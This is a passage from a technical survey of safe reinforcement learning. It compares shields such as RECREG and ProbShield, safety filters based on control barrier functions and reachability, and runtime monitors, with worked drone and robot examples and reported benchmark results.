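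The main forerunner of RECREG is Recovery RL (2021), which also has a task policy and a backup policy. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, its safety critic predicts the risk of the two policies combined, including the task policy's later actions. Suppose a drone could move to a spot from which the backup policy could always escape, but the task policy would often fly into a wall. Recovery RL may block the move because of the task policy's later mistakes. RECREG allows it because the backup policy can still take over at the next step.

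The methods also learn differently from blocked actions. Recovery RL credits the result to the action the task policy proposed, as if the intervention were part of the environment. RECREG gives a blocked action a value of zero, so the task policy learns to stop proposing it. This works only if rewards are never negative, which the convergence proof assumes. In MediaStreaming, one of the paper's test tasks, the agent receives −1 each time it adds data quickly, so zero is the highest possible value and a blocked action could look better than any permitted one.

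### Dividing the risk between steps

For an episode of $T$ steps, the simplest division gives each step $\epsilon/T$. A total limit of 5% over 400 steps leaves 0.0125% per step. If the episode has no end, the shares can shrink:

$$\epsilon_t=\frac{6\,\epsilon}{\pi^2(t+1)^2}.$$

These add up to exactly $\epsilon$. With a total of 5%, the first step gets 3% and the tenth gets 0.03%, so an agent whose first real choice comes late in the episode can take almost no risk.

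The published theorem's two conditions, on the sum of the shares and on the backup policy's initial risk, are not quite sufficient. Suppose the limit is 10% and a two-step flight has shares of 5% each. At take-off, every action, including the backup policy's, has a 9% risk of an immediate crash. The shield rejects the proposed action because 9% exceeds the 5% share, but the backup policy's action carries the same 9% risk. If the drone survives, the backup policy would have no risk from there, so the shield lets the task policy take a 4% risk. The total risk is 9% + 0.91 × 4% = 12.6%, which exceeds the 10% limit.

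The shares cover only the risks that the task policy adds. Each of its permitted actions can raise the expected risk by at most $\epsilon_t$, while the backup policy's actions leave it unchanged on average. If $r_0$ is the backup policy's risk at the start, the correct bound is therefore

$$\Pr[\text{violation}]\le r_0+\sum_t\epsilon_t.$$

In the example, the engineers should subtract 9% from the limit and divide only the remaining 1%. The published conditions are sufficient when the backup policy starts with no risk.

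Goodall and Belardinelli consider equal shares too cautious in practice and describe a running budget instead. The budget starts at the full limit, and after each step the algorithm subtracts only the immediate risk of a violation at that step. The overall risk can also exceed the limit with this method. Suppose the wind is equally likely to carry the drone into a street where the safest route has an 18% risk or into one that has a route with no risk. The average risk is 9%, so a limit of 10% permits take-off. Take-off has no immediate risk, so the budget is still 10% when the drone reaches the safe street, and the shield allows a shortcut there with a 9% risk. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 9% = 13.5%. ProbShield prevents this because the agent must set a budget for each street before take-off.

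### The comparison with ProbShield

Like ProbShield, RECREG is given the true transition probabilities in its exact mode. The paper compared the two on four small tasks. In one of them, MediaStreaming, an agent must go 40 steps without letting a data buffer run empty. The numbers after ± are standard errors.

| Task | Safety target | RECREG reward | RECREG safety | ProbShield reward | ProbShield safety |
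|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 ± 0.009 | −26.0 | 0.990 ± 0.005 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.93 | 0.978 ± 0.011 |
| Grid with bombs | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 ± 0.002 | 19.0 | 0.985 ± 0.006 |
| Mini Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 ± 0.002 | 0.966 | 0.993 ± 0.003 |

RECREG earned more reward on every task. On MediaStreaming, its measured safety was 0.951, below the target of 0.96. The shortfall is one standard error, so it could be due to chance, and ProbShield missed its target by a similar margin on the grid. But a method that keeps a running budget can exceed it, so RECREG may also have violated the limit. Testing the finished policy over many more episodes would show which explanation is right.

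ProbShield earned a lower reward, although its best policy is as good as any policy within the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to its larger action space, because the agent must learn to assign budgets as well as choose actions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the shield, because the learning algorithms also differed. RECREG stored a separate value for each state-action pair, while ProbShield trained a neural network with PPO.

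### Learning the risk from experience

RECREG has two further modes for when the probabilities are not given. Both assume that any excessive danger shows up within a known number of steps $H$. For example, a car that brakes too late hits the obstacle within seconds.

The model-based mode counts transitions and uses the observed frequencies to estimate the probability of a violation within $H$ steps. It allows an action only if this estimate is at most $\epsilon_t-\epsilon'$, where $\epsilon'$ is a tolerance for errors in the model.

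The model-free mode builds no model. It learns the risk directly, with one table for each number of steps already looked ahead:

$$Q^{(i)}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{c(s,a,s'),\;Q^{(i+1)}\big(s',\pi_{\text{safe}}(s')\big)\big\}\Big].$$

The cost $c$ is 1 if the next state $s'$ violates the requirement, and $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the backup policy. The shield allows an action if $Q^{(0)}(s,a)\le\epsilon_t$. Looking up this value is faster than analysing a model. On the small Pac-Man task, the lookup mode ran at about 2,600 steps per second, compared with 250 for the model-based mode with exact calculations and 27 with simulated trajectories. But the lookup mode's guarantee applies only in the limit, as the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

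The Pac-Man results show how much the missing probabilities matter. The agent earned a reward of 1 for collecting one piece of food, and the ghost was allowed to catch the agent in at most 1% of episodes.

| RECREG mode | Reward | Episodes in which the ghost caught the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.995 | 0.3% |
| Model-based | 0.063 | 1.6% |
| Model-free | 0.912 | 10.6% |

The model-based mode was fairly safe but almost useless, while the model-free mode was useful but exceeded the limit tenfold. The measurements cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they exclude the worst early mistakes.

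Pac-Man was the largest of the nine tabular tasks, with 8,124 states, and results on smaller ones were better. On bridge crossing, both learning modes reached the goal in nearly every episode with a safety of 0.998, while three CMDP algorithms never reached the goal. Each learning mode met the safety target listed in the results tables on five of the nine tasks. The paper's description of the bomb grid gives a looser target for the larger version, 97.5% instead of 99%, and with that figure the model-free mode met the target on eight tasks. CMDP algorithms sometimes did better. On one simple grid, CPO met the target with a perfect reward of 1.00, compared with 0.91 for model-free RECREG and 0.71 for the model-based mode.

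### How much data the theorem requires

The model-based mode has a guarantee for finite data. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the shield's check is correct at a given step if the agent has tried every action in every state about

$$\Big(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\Big)^2|S|\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}\Big)$$

times, up to a constant factor. For a horizon of 20, a tolerance of 0.01, 100 states, 4 actions and $\delta=0.05$, this is

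$$\Big(\frac{20}{0.01}\Big)^2\times100\times\ln\!\Big(\frac{400}{0.05}\Big)\approx4{,}000{,}000\times100\times9.0\approx3.6\text{ billion}$$

visits to each state-action pair. The explicit inequality in the paper's appendix, which includes the constants, gives about 630 million. With 400 pairs, even this lower figure means 250 billion steps. A drone that makes ten decisions per second would need 800 years. A simulator that runs a million steps per second would need three days, provided that it can start from any state.

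The horizon accounts for most of the samples required. Errors at each of the 20 steps can add up, so to keep the total error below 0.01, the model must be accurate to within 0.01/20 = 0.0005 at every step. Even a standard 95% estimate of a single 10% gust probability needs about 1.4 million trials to be that accurate. The factor of 100 arises because the theorem covers models in which any action can lead to any of the 100 states, although a drone usually has only a few possible next cells. The theorem also requires the same accuracy everywhere, even in open sky far from any building.

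The experiments involved far fewer visits than this. With the paper's Pac-Man settings, the formula requires about 260 trillion visits per pair, but training took only minutes to hours. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the Pac-Man agent, and the method's good results on other tasks are evidence only about those tasks. An engineer using this mode should test whether the risk limit holds rather than treat it as a proven bound.

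Robust shields avoid part of this problem because they compute the guarantee from the data already collected. Engineers need precise estimates only where the risk is close to the limit. In the earlier example, 1,000 trials for each of two steps were enough to allow a move that looked risky, because even the worst case in the interval was acceptable.

### Looking ahead in a learned model

Tables of counts don't work when the agent's observations are camera images, because the same image rarely appears twice. Latent shielding instead uses a neural network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and learns to predict how this state changes after an action. A shield can then use the network to simulate what might follow a proposed action, and block the action if too many of the simulated futures contain a violation.

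*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) tested this idea with look-aheads of two and six steps. A model that has seen little data makes poor predictions, so training began without the shield. In one environment, the shield was off for the first 10 episodes, on in every third episode until the 20th, on in every second until the 30th, and always on after that. In tests, the trained agent committed one-seventh as many violations as an unshielded one. But it still averaged slightly under one violation per episode in the easiest version of the environment, which is far from a safety guarantee.

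Goodall and Belardinelli's approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), from 2023, belongs to the same family, and they compared RECREG with it. Both methods ran on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a latent model and trains its policies on simulated experience. They were tested on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine with a limited oxygen supply rescues divers, under two safety rules. The first rule required the submarine to avoid enemies, never run out of oxygen and surface only with a diver on board. The second required it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The table gives average rewards and violations per 10,000 steps over five training runs.

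| Method | Rule 1: reward | Rule 1: violations | Rule 2: reward | Rule 2: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no safety method | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| AMBS | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |

The two shields were about equally safe, and both kept the agent's reward high. RECREG earned more reward under the second rule, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. Under the first rule, ordinary good play already avoids most violations, so the shields had fewer left to prevent. On three robot navigation tasks, the paper calls the two shields almost inseparable. Both had far fewer violations than DreamerV3 alone, but also earned less reward.

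None of these results carries a guarantee. RECREG allowed a risk of 1% at every step, and a Seaquest episode can last 27,000 steps, so the allowed risks add up to 270, while the theorem requires a sum below 1. At 4.4 violations per 10,000 steps, a full-length episode would contain about 12. The shield also estimated each risk from 512 simulated futures, whereas the paper's formula requires about 106,000 for its chosen tolerance and confidence. If an action's true risk is 2%, there is about a 6% chance that five or fewer of the 512 futures contain a violation, in which case the shield allows the action.

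Running more simulations does not correct errors in the latent model. A model trained on data without power-line collisions may predict that the drone passes through a power line in all 512 futures. To check for such errors, engineers can record the predicted risk before each action and compare it with what happens. If violations follow 5% of the actions with a predicted risk of 1%, the model underestimates the risk. The check works only for dangers that occur in the test flights.

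Engineers can also train a shield that doesn't predict the future. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Bethell and colleagues (2025) for black-box environments, in which the agent can act but has no model of the environment. The shield is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, and the method adjusts the safety threshold in a later phase of training. This shield needs the least prior knowledge of any described here. But its threshold applies to the network's output, which is not a crash probability, so engineers can find out how much risk a setting permits only by counting crashes.

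### Where data about danger come from

A shield needs data about dangerous actions to estimate their risk, but it prevents the agent from collecting those data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* gives the example of an action whose risk lies between 10% and 30% when the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action. If the agent can learn about the action only by trying it, the interval never narrows, and the shield may block a safe action forever or, in the extreme case, prevent the agent from exploring at all.

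An optimistic shield uses the lower end of the interval, 10%, and allows the action. If the true risk is 30%, the agent learns this by crashing. After 100 attempts and 30 crashes, a 95% interval runs from 21% to 40%, and the shield blocks the action. Optimism can make sense in a simulator or for a cheap toy robot. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* tests both approaches in a method that recomputes the shield as the agent collects data. The method assumes that the engineers know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. It also assumes that every episode begins at the normal starting point, so the agent cannot simply sample each dangerous state in turn.

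Prior knowledge, when available, is the easiest way to handle unknown dynamics. The methods that count transitions estimate each state and action separately, so they cannot use a thousand gusts measured over an open field to predict gusts beside a building. If the engineers can justify assuming that the wind is the same in both places, the drone can measure it over the field without risking a crash. Vignola and colleagues' algorithm relied on a similar assumption, that nearby states behave alike. If the equations of motion are known except for a few constants, a proof that covers a range of values for those constants can also supply the shield. All of these guarantees fail if the assumption behind them is wrong, for example because buildings funnel the wind.

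Simulated crashes do no damage and can be repeated without limit, so robust shielding can sample every action in every state. But more samples do not correct errors in the simulator. If the simulated wind gusts on 5% of steps, 20,000 samples give an interval of roughly 4.7% to 5.3%, which excludes the real rate if gusts occur on 15% of real steps. Engineers can compare the simulator with real flights in safe places and widen the intervals to cover any difference they find.

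Cautious expansion starts with a small set of actions that are known to be safe and adds others as evidence accumulates. It suits environments where danger increases gradually. For example, a drone can fly 10 metres from a wall, then 9, and measure how far the gusts push it. It works poorly when the danger is sudden, as with a thin cable, because measurements taken 2 metres away give no warning of it. It also requires a safe starting point, which Vignola and colleagues' race car had.

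The remaining option is to accept violations early in training, as *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* did. Engineers can estimate the number of violations in advance. To show with 95% confidence that an action has a crash probability below 1%, they need about 300 attempts without a crash. If the true probability is 5%, they can expect 15 crashes in those 300 attempts. That may be acceptable for a robot that bumps into foam blocks, but the data for a drone that will fly above a street would have to come from a simulator or a closed test site.

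Engineers can tell whether exploration has stalled by recording the width of each action's interval and how often the shield blocks that action. If an action is blocked every day and its interval has not narrowed for a month, more flying will not help, and engineers will have to get the missing data from another source.

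## Filtering actions in continuous control

A shield for a grid can check every state and action in advance. A wheeled robot's position, speed and commanded velocity can take any value in a range, so a shield cannot list them all. A safety filter instead computes at each control step which commands are safe in the current state. If the policy's command is unsafe, the filter replaces it with the closest safe one.

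### The barrier condition

The most common kind of filter relies on a control barrier function $h$, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. (Some authors reverse the sign, including Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*.) The filter accepts a command $u$ in state $x$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x),$$

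where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that command, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin. At the edge of the safe set $h$ is zero, so the condition stops it from falling any further. For $h$ to count as a control barrier function, at least one command must meet the condition in every safe state.

Suppose a robot is at position $x=8$ metres in a corridor that ends in a wall at 10 metres. Let $h=10-x$ be the distance to the wall. If the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity $u$, then $\dot h=-u$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the condition becomes $-u\ge-0.5\times2$, so the robot may move towards the wall at no more than 1 metre per second. At position 9 the limit is 0.5, and at 9.9 it is 0.05. Even a robot that always moves at the limit never reaches the wall. After four seconds it is still $2e^{-2}\approx0.27$ metres away.

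With $\alpha=5$, the same robot could move at 10 metres per second from position 8. A higher rate leaves more of the policy's commands unchanged, but the robot then slows down later and more sharply.

### Finding the nearest safe command

The filter chooses its replacement by solving a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program. For a robot that moves at the commanded velocity, it is

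$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u\;\lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla h(x)^\top u\ge-\alpha\,h(x).$$

With a single condition, no solver is necessary. If the policy's command breaks the condition, the answer is

$$u_{\text{safe}}=u_{\text{policy}}+\frac{b-a^\top u_{\text{policy}}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a,\qquad a=\nabla h(x),\quad b=-\alpha\,h(x).$$

Suppose the robot can also move sideways, and its policy commands 3 metres per second towards the wall and 2 along it. Here $a=(-1,0)$ and $b=-1$, so the formula adds $(-2,0)$ and the command becomes $(1,2)$. The robot approaches the wall more slowly and moves along it as fast as before.

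*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) used this formula to filter actions in 4,096 parallel simulations. With several obstacles or motor limits, the filter has to meet more conditions and usually needs a numerical solver.

### Braking distance and the largest safe set

Real robots cannot change velocity instantly. If the robot at position 8 is moving at 3 metres per second and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs $3^2/2=4.5$ metres to stop. It will hit the wall whatever it does, even though $h=2$ looks like a comfortable margin.

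Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for finding every state from which the robot can still stay safe. It computes the smallest margin that the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

$$V(x)=\max_\pi\,\min_{t\ge0}\,h(x_t).$$

For a robot moving towards the wall at speed $v$, this is $10-x-v^2/2$. At position 8 the value is 1.5 at a speed of 1, zero at a speed of 2 and −2.5 at a speed of 3. The states with a value of zero or more form the largest safe set, the continuous counterpart of a shield's winning region. In discrete time the value satisfies

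$$V(x)=\min\Big\{h(x),\;\max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the next state. An algorithm can start with $V=h$ and apply this equation until the values stop changing. If wind or another vehicle can interfere, the algorithm assumes the worst interference at every step. The filter then accepts a command if the next state has a value of at least zero, and otherwise applies the safest command available.

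*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of ignoring braking distance. Its simulated vehicle had to stay within 1 unit of the centre of a line, had a maximum acceleration of 1, and earned more reward near two points outside the permitted range. The best possible controller earned −219.4 with no violations. Policies trained with a barrier filter that treated velocity as instantly adjustable stayed safe in 99.95% of episodes at a filter rate of 0.5, but earned only −241.4. At a rate of 3, they left the permitted range in every episode.

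The braking formula explains both results. One unit from the boundary, a rate of 3 permits a speed of 3, but the vehicle needs 4.5 units to stop from that speed. A rate of 0.5 permits a speed of only 0.5, although the vehicle could stop in time from a speed of 1.4.

### Keeping an escape route ready

A predictive safety filter doesn't compute the safe set in advance. At each step, it looks for a short plan that begins as close as possible to the policy's command and ends somewhere safe:

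$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}}\lVert u_0-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_0=x,\;\;z_{i+1}=\bar f(z_i,u_i),\;\;z_i\in X_{\text{safe}},\;\;z_H\in X_{\text{end}}.$$

Here $\bar f$ is the model of the robot, $z_i$ is a predicted state and $H$ is the number of steps in the plan. $X_{\text{end}}$ is a set of states from which a simple, known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely, for example by making it stand still. The robot carries out only $u_0$ and then plans again, keeping the rest of the plan as a backup. To allow for model errors, the filter can predict a set of possible states at each step and require all of them to be safe.

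*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested such a filter on a small drone. In simulation, the filter planned 20 steps ahead at 50 steps per second, a horizon of 0.4 seconds. Such a short horizon can make a filter very cautious. The wall robot can slow by only 0.4 metres per second in that time, so if standing still is its only safe ending, the filter would limit it to about that speed even in open space. A longer plan or a larger set of safe endings avoids this, but each takes more work.

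A filter can simulate one fixed escape manoeuvre, which is simpler than optimising a plan. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues simulated each proposed command followed by a backup policy, and accepted the command if the simulated car reached a known safe state, such as a stop. On two Safety Gymnasium tasks, the car had no violations in any of the five training runs, though this result depends on an accurate simulator.

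Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, applied a filter at a higher level of control in a simulated drifting car. The filter adjusted only the curvature of the path the policy proposed, and a separate controller calculated the steering and tyre forces.

### Cost as the number of dimensions grows

| Filter | What engineers need first | Work at each step | Main difficulty with many state variables |
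|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid $h$ | A formula or small quadratic program | Finding a valid $h$ |
| Reachability on a grid | Equations of motion and limits on disturbances | Looking up a value | The grid grows exponentially |
| Predictive | A model, a bound on its error and a set of safe endings | Optimising a whole plan | The optimisation becomes slow |
| Neural reachability | A simulator for training | Running a network | The network's errors remove the guarantee |

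A grid with 100 points per variable needs 10,000 points to cover the wall robot's position and speed, but would need $10^{24}$ to cover the drone's 12 state variables. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, so they trained a neural network to approximate the value function. A filter that relied on this network alone allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO.

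Predictive filters need less preparation but more computation during operation. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone simulation, a training step took about 12 milliseconds with the filter and 2 without it. In a second simulation, which also ran the drone's internal software, the filter added about 2 milliseconds to a step of 14.

FAITH avoids optimisation during operation. One network, $Q$, learns to predict the worst violation that will follow an action if the robot then acts as safely as possible, with positive values for violations. A second network learns to correct the policy's action $a$ to $a'$ by minimising

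$$\lVert a'-a\rVert^2+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;Q(s,a')+\delta\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin. On two small tasks, a search through 1,025 random actions at each step was 18 times slower than this network. Search also scales badly. For a humanoid with 29 joints, trying only ten positions per joint would mean $10^{29}$ combinations.

Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on such a humanoid in simulation. The robot had to walk at a commanded velocity while keeping its whole body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. The barrier filters in the table simplified the robot to a disc that moves at the commanded velocity.

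| Filter | Safe episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Barrier, rate 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Barrier, rate 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Barrier, rate 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |

FAITH had about 2 unsafe episodes out of 4,096, and the barrier filter with a rate of 1 had about 12, at almost the same return. The simple model therefore worked well for walking, even though it left out nearly all of the robot's joints. Neither it nor FAITH came with a guarantee for the full robot.

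### Meeting deadlines throughout learning

A barrier function can also enforce a deadline if $h$ measures spare time instead of distance. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, used this idea to enforce signal temporal logic (STL) requirements from the first training episode. For a single target, their function is

$$b=\tau-\frac{D+v_{\text{target}}\,\tau}{u_{\max}-d_{\max}},$$

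where $\tau$ is the time left, $D$ is the distance to the target, $v_{\text{target}}$ is the target's top speed, $u_{\max}$ is the agent's top speed and $d_{\max}$ is the strongest disturbance. The fraction is the travel time if the target flees at full speed and the wind always blows against the agent.

Suppose a drone must reach a moving charger within 60 seconds. The charger is 30 metres away and can move at 0.5 metres per second. The drone can fly at 2 metres per second in still air, but may face a headwind of up to 0.5 metres per second. The worst-case travel time is $(30+0.5\times60)/1.5=40$ seconds, so the drone has 20 seconds to spare. It can pursue its reward for now, but the filter steers it towards the charger as the spare time runs out.

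When there are several targets, an algorithm first finds an order in which the agent can meet every deadline. It prioritizes orders with fewer repeat visits because they leave more time for exploration. Each target then has its own sequential barrier function, which includes the worst-case travel time between earlier targets. The filter enforces the function with the least spare time.

A quadratic program finds the smallest correction that meets the barrier condition. If the agent's top speed makes this impossible, the program relaxes the condition by a slack $\epsilon$. Yüksel and colleagues prove that $b\ge-\epsilon/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ plays the role of $\alpha$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and slack of at most 0.2, the agent is at most two time steps late. However, the program sets the slack as it runs, with no preset limit, so engineers cannot use the theorem to bound the delay in advance.

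The method was tested in two simulations with episodes of 300 steps. In the first, the agent had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, and it met the requirement 99.56% of the time during learning. In the second, it had to reach two randomly moving targets in separate time windows, stay at each for 10 steps and visit a charger every 110 steps. It succeeded 95.2% of the time. The failures were mostly late arrivals. Both agents earned less reward than an unconstrained one because they had to leave the rewarding area.

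The method assumes that the agent can immediately move in any direction and that engineers know the top speeds of the targets and the disturbance. A fixed-wing drone, however, would need time to turn. Yüksel and colleagues suggest adding turning time to the function, but they did not test this or run any hardware experiments.

### How filters fail, and what the logs show

Sometimes no command satisfies every safety condition. If a person walks towards a robot that has a wall behind it, the condition for the person may require the robot to back away while the condition for the wall forbids it. The solver then reports that the problem is infeasible or, if the engineers allowed slack, the log shows slack above zero. Engineers must decide beforehand what the robot should do then. FAITH's network is designed to choose the action with the smallest predicted violation. In simulated tests with hard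 pushes, the humanoid learned to fall away from the protected area. In episodes where every method failed, the humanoid entered the area by about 15 centimetres on average with FAITH and about 17 with the barrier filters. This difference is small relative to the variation between episodes.

Kushwaha and Biron list deadlock, where the robot gets stuck, and infeasibility as open problems for barrier filters. For example, if a goal is directly behind a pillar, the policy may keep commanding the robot straight ahead while the filter cancels the motion. The log then contains large corrections and almost no movement, but no solver errors.

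**The actuators reach their limits.** The filter may command more braking than the motors can deliver. In the log, the motors are at maximum effort while $h$ falls faster than the condition allows. Engineers can prevent this by including the braking limit in $h$, as in the reachability example.

**Updates come too slowly.** The wall robot is allowed to move at 1 metre per second from position 8, but if it holds that command for three seconds, it passes through the wall. For a flat wall, the time between updates must not exceed $1/\alpha$, which is two seconds here. Curved boundaries need faster updates. Suppose a robot's policy always commands 2 metres per second along a round fence with a radius of 5 metres. With $\alpha=0.5$ and an update every half second, the robot settles nearly 40 centimetres outside the fence. With 100 updates per second, the error is about 8 millimetres. Yang and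 colleagues prove that the error vanishes as the time step approaches zero. If violations shrink when engineers raise the update rate, slow updates are probably the cause. Engineers can then check for late timestamps to see whether a slow solver is delaying the updates.

The filter's model has errors, which engineers can measure by logging the difference between each predicted state and the state that follows. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured a maximum error of 0.0205 for their first simulation. The maximum for the hardware experiments was 0.1267, but they designed the filter for errors of up to 0.0515 because many readings were outliers. Some recorded errors therefore exceeded the bound that the filter's guarantee assumes.

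### Training with the filter on

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not reduce the reward a policy can earn, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. Such a filter makes every command safe and leaves already safe commands unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available. A barrier function with a low rate is not a perfect filter, because it blocks some safe commands. The result is consistent with Heck and colleagues' impossibility theorem because the permitted probability of a violation is zero. The proof also assumes that training starts in the largest safe set, that the dynamics never change and that the same filter stays on after training.

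A policy trained without the filter may perform badly when the filter is added later. On a simulated car task, Zhang and colleagues' policy scored 19.2 when trained with the filter and 9.0 when trained without it, with a filter used in both tests. A policy trained without the filter may keep choosing actions that the filter has to correct, which can make the robot's commands switch rapidly back and forth. This is called chattering, and it appears in the log as large changes between consecutive commands.

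Conversely, a policy trained with the filter can come to depend on it. At position 8, the wall robot moves at 1 metre per second whether its policy commands 1 or 3, so training does not favour 1. Without the filter, a policy that commands 3 drives the robot into the wall. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the size of the filter's correction.

As with a post-shield, the value estimate should credit the outcome to the executed action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends this. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues add that algorithms such as PPO must instead record the proposed action.

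Two sets of experiments measured this dependence. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, a task with a maximum return of 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

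The larger penalty almost removed the dependence as measured by return, but every policy still violated constraints when it flew without the filter.

Yang and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. A policy trained with only a filter succeeded in 98.8% of 1,000 tests with the filter on and 38.7% with it off, which is worse than the 51.4% achieved by a policy trained with no safety method. Adding a reward for safe proposals raised the results to 99.0% with the filter on and 92.7% with it off. A policy trained with the reward alone achieved 91.9% without a filter, so training with the filter added little to unfiltered performance when there were no random disturbances. With disturbances, the gap was larger, at 91.7% for training with both and 87.6% for the reward alone.

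Engineers can detect a policy's dependence on the filter by plotting the size and frequency of corrections during training. If both stay high while the return rises, the policy is probably relying on the filter. They can confirm this by switching the filter off in a simulator.

### Evidence from hardware

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew each of their policies five times on a real drone with the filter on. The maximum return was 375. The policy trained with the filter and a correction penalty of 1 scored 316, while one trained with neither a filter nor a penalty scored 264. But a policy trained with a simple penalty for violations and no filter scored 312, so most of the improvement did not require filtering during training.

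Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots for a game in which each player tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The team first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy with that filter on and kept it on afterwards. In simulation, the method won more often than eight other safe reinforcement learning methods. The robot also played against a human on a real field, where it scored as the attacker and, as the defender, kept the human from scoring. The paper's theorem covers only games in which both players commit to safe moves, which a human opponent may not do.

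Yang and colleagues removed the filter before deployment, arguing that noisy position estimates make filters hard to run on real humanoids. Their humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, which a policy trained without the safety method failed to do. They reported no failure rate for these demonstrations, and in their navigation tests removing the filter raised failures from 1.0% to 7.3%. It is safer to keep the filter where the sensors and onboard computer can support it. Training with a correction penalty is still worthwhile because it reduces the harm if the filter stops working.

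## Monitoring the system while it runs

Shields and filters change what the drone does, whereas a runtime monitor only observes it. After each step, the monitor reads the new events and reports whether the requirement is met, broken or still undecided. Because it checks only what has already happened, engineers can use it without a model of the system's environment.

### Why a verdict can stay undecided

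Suppose a drone must stay below 50 metres until it is clear of an airport, written $\textit{low}\,U\,\textit{clear}$ in temporal logic. While the drone is low and still near the airport, the verdict is undecided, because later steps could settle it either way. The verdict becomes "met" when the drone leaves the airport zone, or "broken" if it climbs too high first. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that both verdicts are permanent, because the monitor gives them only when no continuation could change the result.

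Some requirements allow only one definite verdict. If a drone must land within 30 steps of loading, a monitor can detect that the rule has been broken but can never confirm that it has been met. Without the deadline, the monitor can do neither, so it reports "undecided" forever. *Runtime Verification* calls a record of events "ugly" if no continuation can settle the verdict. Some monitors give more detail by reporting "possibly broken" while a landing is still due and "possibly met" otherwise.

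To build a monitor, software translates both the formula and its negation into automata. After each step, the verdict is "met" if only the formula's automaton still has an acceptable continuation, "broken" if only the negation's has one, and "undecided" if both do. The software combines the two automata into one deterministic machine before deployment, so the running monitor only looks up its next state in a table. According to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025), the machine's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but the 30-step loading rule needs only 32 states.

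The monitor reports the loading rule as "broken" when the thirtieth step has passed and the drone is still in the air. The operator can then investigate or ground the fleet, but can no longer prevent the violation. To predict the violation, a monitor would also need an estimate of how long landing will take. If the nearest pad is 12 steps away, the monitor must warn the drone with at least 12 steps left. Preventing the violation also requires a controller that can respond to the warning in time.

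### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, such as a learned policy, with a simple one that engineers trust. A monitor lets the complex controller run but switches to the simple one before the system reaches a state from which the simple one could not recover. Goodall and Belardinelli name Simplex as one of the ideas behind shielding. Their own shield checks at every step whether the backup policy should act, whereas a Simplex system can keep the trusted controller running until the danger has passed.

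The switching point depends on how long recovery takes. Suppose a drone is flying towards restricted airspace at 10 metres per second, and its trusted controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared and then hovers. Braking takes two seconds and $10^2/(2\times5)=10$ metres. The monitor checks the drone every 0.1 seconds and the handover takes another 0.2, so the learned policy may keep control for 0.3 seconds after the drone passes the switching point. In the worst case it accelerates throughout that time. If $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay, $a$ the greatest acceleration, $b$ the braking rate and $e$ the largest position error, the monitor must switch at a distance of at least

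$$D=vt+\tfrac12at^2+\frac{(v+at)^2}{2b}+e.$$

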